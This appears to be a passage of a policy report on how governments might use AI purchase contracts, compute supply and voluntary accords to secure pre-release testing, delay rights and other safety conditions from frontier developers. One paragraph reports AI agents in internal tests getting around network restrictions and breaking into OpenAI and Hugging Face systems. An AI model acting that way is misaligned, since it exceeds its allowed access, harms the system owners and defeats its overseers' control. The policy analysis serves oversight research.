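A government customer would put this right in its purchase contract. It would first apply to the developer's next model, because the current one is already on sale. The evaluators could ask the new model thousands of questions and, if the developer agreed, see how it answered with its safeguards switched off. They couldn't see how the developer had trained the model or used it internally.

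*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident between May and July 2026 in which AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions. The agents broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engineers noticed some of the traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. A right to delay releases would not have helped, because the agents did the damage during OpenAI's own tests.

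Some breaches would be easy to detect, such as putting a model on sale early. It would be much harder to tell whether the developer had given the evaluators one version and sold another. The evaluators could record a digital fingerprint of the weights they tested, but the public uses the model through servers the developer controls, where the government can't compare fingerprints. The developer could also describe a large change as a minor update that needs no test.

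If the government found a breach, it could end the contract, but that would not deter the largest developers. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $186 million a day. If a new model would raise its sales by 5%, delaying the release by 30 days would cost about $280 million in revenue, more than the $200 million ceiling of its two-year Pentagon agreement. Some of that revenue would arrive later, but customers who chose a rival in the meantime might not come back.

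The developer might still sign. If it released four models a year and expected a one in fifty chance of a delay each time, the clause would cost it about $22 million a year on average, which a contract worth $100 million a year could cover. But once the evaluators ordered a delay, the developer would lose $280 million by complying or the rest of the contract by refusing, and it would do better to refuse and release the model. The clause would therefore fail the first time the government tried to use it, unless the developer feared something worse than losing the contract, such as a public scandal or a new law.

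### The same right, in return for chips

A state that lends chips can use the access agreement to require tests earlier, at set points during training. The operator can hold back the next block of computing time until the evaluators have a copy of the partly trained model. The evaluators can also read the training logs, as South Korea's reviewers did. The operator knows at once if the developer skips a test, because the training runs on the state's own machines.

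The state could go further and keep the weights on its cluster until the tests were over. The operator could block attempts to copy them out, so the developer would have nothing to release. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield suggests that a regulator with legal power over releases might ask for more tests, more safeguards, or further training on different data before approving a model's release. Evaluators on a state cluster could ask for the same.

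The developer would have to comply or start again unless it had a copy of the model, which it could finish on rented chips. A frontier developer would anticipate this and insist on keeping copies. It would probably also do much of the later work, such as teaching the model to use software tools, on its own machines, where the model might gain dangerous skills that the evaluators never saw.

At the rents used earlier, 10,000 chips cost between $175 million and $600 million a year. The higher figure would cover the cost to Anthropic of two 30-day delays. But a cluster that size is too small for its main training runs, so Anthropic would use it for something less important, and the evaluators would test that instead.

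A small company like Motif would probably accept the whole arrangement, since six months of chips worth $23 million would far outweigh any sales it lost in a month. The state would then have the right to delay models that are well behind the frontier and less likely to need delaying. South Korea's timetable would also have made delays difficult, because the ministry judged its teams on models they had already published. An evaluator who postponed a release could have eliminated a team from the state's contest.

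### Five conditions in the two roles

| Condition | Buying AI services | Evidence | Supplying compute | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Weak. The rules cover systems that hold government information, and the commercial weights can be elsewhere | Real agreements for classified work | Strong while the only copy is on the state's machines, and nothing after that | Reasoning |
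| Testing before release | Moderate. The government can test and reject what it buys, but has little to stop sales to others | GSA's clause for testing, reasoning for delay | Strong over companies short of chips, because tests can start during training | Reasoning |
| Incident reporting | Moderate. The seller must report some problems with the product, but not accidents elsewhere in the company | GSA's clause | Moderate during training, when the operator can see odd network traffic, and weak after release | Reasoning |
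| Limits on use | Strong over the government's own staff, and nothing over other customers | OpenAI's Pentagon agreement | Weak. The state can write limits into a licence but can't watch the users | Reasoning |
| Limits on training | Strong for government data, weak for everything else | Terms that agencies must put in their contracts | Strong. Reviewers can read the logs and withdraw support | South Korea's rule on training from scratch |

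Every entry for buying is based at least partly on terms the US government has used or requires its agencies to use. Only one entry for supplying compute is based on a real agreement, and that agreement was with companies well behind the frontier. South Korea imposed its rule for national independence, but the ministry could use the same logs to check a safety rule, such as a ban on training with certain biological data.

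Some terms of actual compute schemes make safety conditions harder to enforce. The European Union and South Korea both reward companies for publishing their models. Once a developer publishes its weights, protecting them from theft serves no purpose, and nobody can enforce limits on their use.

To get developers to secure their model weights, a government may do better to offer security help than chips. RAND, a research organisation, defines five levels of security for AI developers, and Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third. A company might need help from intelligence agencies to reach the highest levels, which are meant to keep out other states. In June 2026, President Trump told defence and intelligence officials to offer willing companies help with protecting their models (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The help could include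 secret information about threats, vetting of staff, and better protection for data centres. No private supplier can match all of this, so the government could ask for a security standard in return, though the memorandum doesn't include that instruction.

### Testing that developers already allow

Developers already let governments test their models before release, but do not give them the right to delay it. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does the testing. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements in August 2024, and MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026.

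NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI models with the safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. GSA's clause, by comparison, lets an agency test the product it has bought, with the safeguards on.

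The announcement mentions no purchase or grant of chips in return, and the dates suggest there was none. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to testing almost a year before their Pentagon awards. Google and xAI received awards in July 2025 but didn't sign these agreements with CAISI until ten months later, so the Pentagon evidently didn't insist on them first. In June 2026, three months after the Pentagon excluded it, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models.

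Developers cooperate partly because they fear stricter measures. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that AI companies saw a need to work with the government "to avoid more draconian steps". Cooperation also helps them, because government experts know about weapons and foreign hackers and can look for dangers that a company's own staff might miss.

Britain's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, also relies on voluntary access. In late 2024 it worked with its American counterpart to test an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Neither government made the tests a condition of buying AI services or supplying computing time. Britain came closer to combining the roles in July 2025, when it signed a memorandum with OpenAI that covered the use of AI in public services, investment in data centres, and sharing technical information with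 the institute. But the memorandum isn't legally binding, so OpenAI could stop cooperating with the institute without breaking a contract.

The Trump administration considered giving the government power to delay AI releases, then dropped the idea. In May 2026, Politico reported on a possible executive order that could have made companies wait for a government "green light", according to the Miami Herald. The order Trump signed on 2 June instead asks developers to take part voluntarily. An earlier version gave the government 90 days for its review, and Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the final version allowed 30.

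Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) states that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release, so a developer that takes part can go ahead after 30 days whatever the evaluators have found. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law to stop foreigners from using Fable.

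Officials finished the details of the voluntary scheme in August but had not published them by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centres, which don't take money from developers, check the assessments.

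The evaluators' independence also affects what a government would have to offer for a right to delay. A developer might accept a 30-day delay from scientists who use it only when they find a danger. It would ask for much more if it thought the White House might use the delay to win an unrelated argument. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that officials at CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

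### What stands behind the White House accord

The same administration has persuaded six companies to promise safety measures without buying anything from them or lending them chips in return. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) describes its four recommendations. Companies should have internal controls that track what their models can do in sensitive areas such as biology and block cyberattacks. A dedicated team should manage them, an outside auditor should check that they work, and an independent committee of the board should oversee the team and review the auditor's reports. The companies had already adopted several of these practices.

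Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

On 3 December the companies met the president's AI task force and agreed on dates:

| What each company promised | By the end of |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff responsible for model safety | December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | December 2026 |
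| A public plan, with dates, for technical controls | December 2026 |
| Minimum internal standards for those controls | January 2027 |
| An attempt to convene independent board members to review compliance | January 2027 |

The promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The last promise is weaker than the others because it says only that each company "will aim to" have the committee meet, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

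Anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year, but it will be much harder to find out what the auditor discovered, because under the accord the company's own board committee reviews the reports. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a credible answer about who controls AI needs a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a tested or previously used power to stop the system. The December announcement provides only the dates. They also write that at most companies an outsider can "ask, warn or publish" but can't stop anything, which seems true of auditors under the accord too.

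A company that breaks its promise faces no stated penalty, though it would suffer some embarrassment and give Congress a reason to act. Basu notes that the accord refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. The companies also learned in June that the Commerce Department can take a model off the market within hours. Purchases may play a part too, because Emil Michael, who negotiated the Pentagon's terms with Anthropic, is a vice chair of the task force. Which of these pressures keeps companies to their promises is guesswork until one misses a deadline. If its government orders then fell while its rivals' didn't, purchaser leverage would be a good explanation. A new export order would suggest that legal power had backed the promises all along.

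A government customer could easily give the accord more force. GSA could require every seller of a frontier model to have an outside auditor and to show the agency a summary of the findings. The six companies have already promised to hire an auditor, so the requirement would cost them almost nothing extra, and even a small contract would be enough to get them to agree. A company that dismissed its auditor would lose the contract, whereas today it would lose only some goodwill. The requirement wouldn't give the auditor the power to delay a release, which would cost the companies far more. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect a similar progression, in which companies first publish how they make decisions, and contracts and laws come later. They point out that banking supervision was an agreement among the banks before it became law.

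### Pressure to loosen limits

A government can use the same leverage to make a developer remove safeguards, as the Pentagon tried to do with Anthropic. Three days after signing the voluntary testing order, Trump issued the national security memorandum that offered companies help with security. The memorandum also requires defence and intelligence agencies to ensure, through contract terms or otherwise, that no company can switch off, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. Under the memorandum, a company must not materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

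The government's reason is that soldiers may die if a tool stops working during an operation. It also argues that responsibility for using force belongs to commanders, who answer to elected leaders, not to an unelected company. The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads responsible for following the law and protecting civil liberties, and forbids unlawful surveillance. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, calls the assurances about rights "lip service".

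Agencies must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that repeatedly act against this policy. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year if national security requires it. Crowell & Moring (2026) see this as an attempt to compel AI companies to follow the administration's policies. Trump also ordered the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons within 90 days. If the Pentagon loosened that policy, OpenAI's limit would loosen too.

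Apart from their objections to particular uses, developers have a practical reason to keep some control over a model, because they often discover its faults after delivery. In June, Anthropic was able to withdraw Fable at once and then add a filter. Under the memorandum, it would need the government's approval to do either on a military system. The administration wanted Anthropic to be able to withdraw a model from the public quickly, and a week earlier it had told its agencies to make sure no company could withdraw one from the military. Those positions are consistent if the government should always make the final decision, but they leave nobody outside the government able to stop a military system that is behaving dangerously.

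In its reply to the June order, Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in statute, according to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). A developer can support a government veto and still want one of its own, because the two would stop different mistakes. The developer could refuse a use that an official has approved but that the model isn't reliable enough for, and the government could block the release of a model that the company has tested too little.

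A government that supplies compute can also weaken safety limits. If it requires a developer to publish its model's weights in return for compute, the developer can no longer cut off users who break its rules, and anyone with modest skill can train the safeguards out of a copy. A government could also lend chips on condition that the developer build a version that refuses fewer requests from the government's police or army.

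Loosening safety measures usually costs a developer less than tightening them, because a separate version with fewer refusals affects one customer, while a delayed release or stricter security affects the whole business. A modest contract may therefore be enough to get a looser model for the government but not a safer one for everyone. American purchases so far fit this pattern. Claude Gov refuses less than the public Claude, and xAI, OpenAI and Google accepted some form of the "any lawful use" term, while no known purchase has given a government the right to delay a public release. The exception was Anthropic's refusal in February to drop its last two limits.
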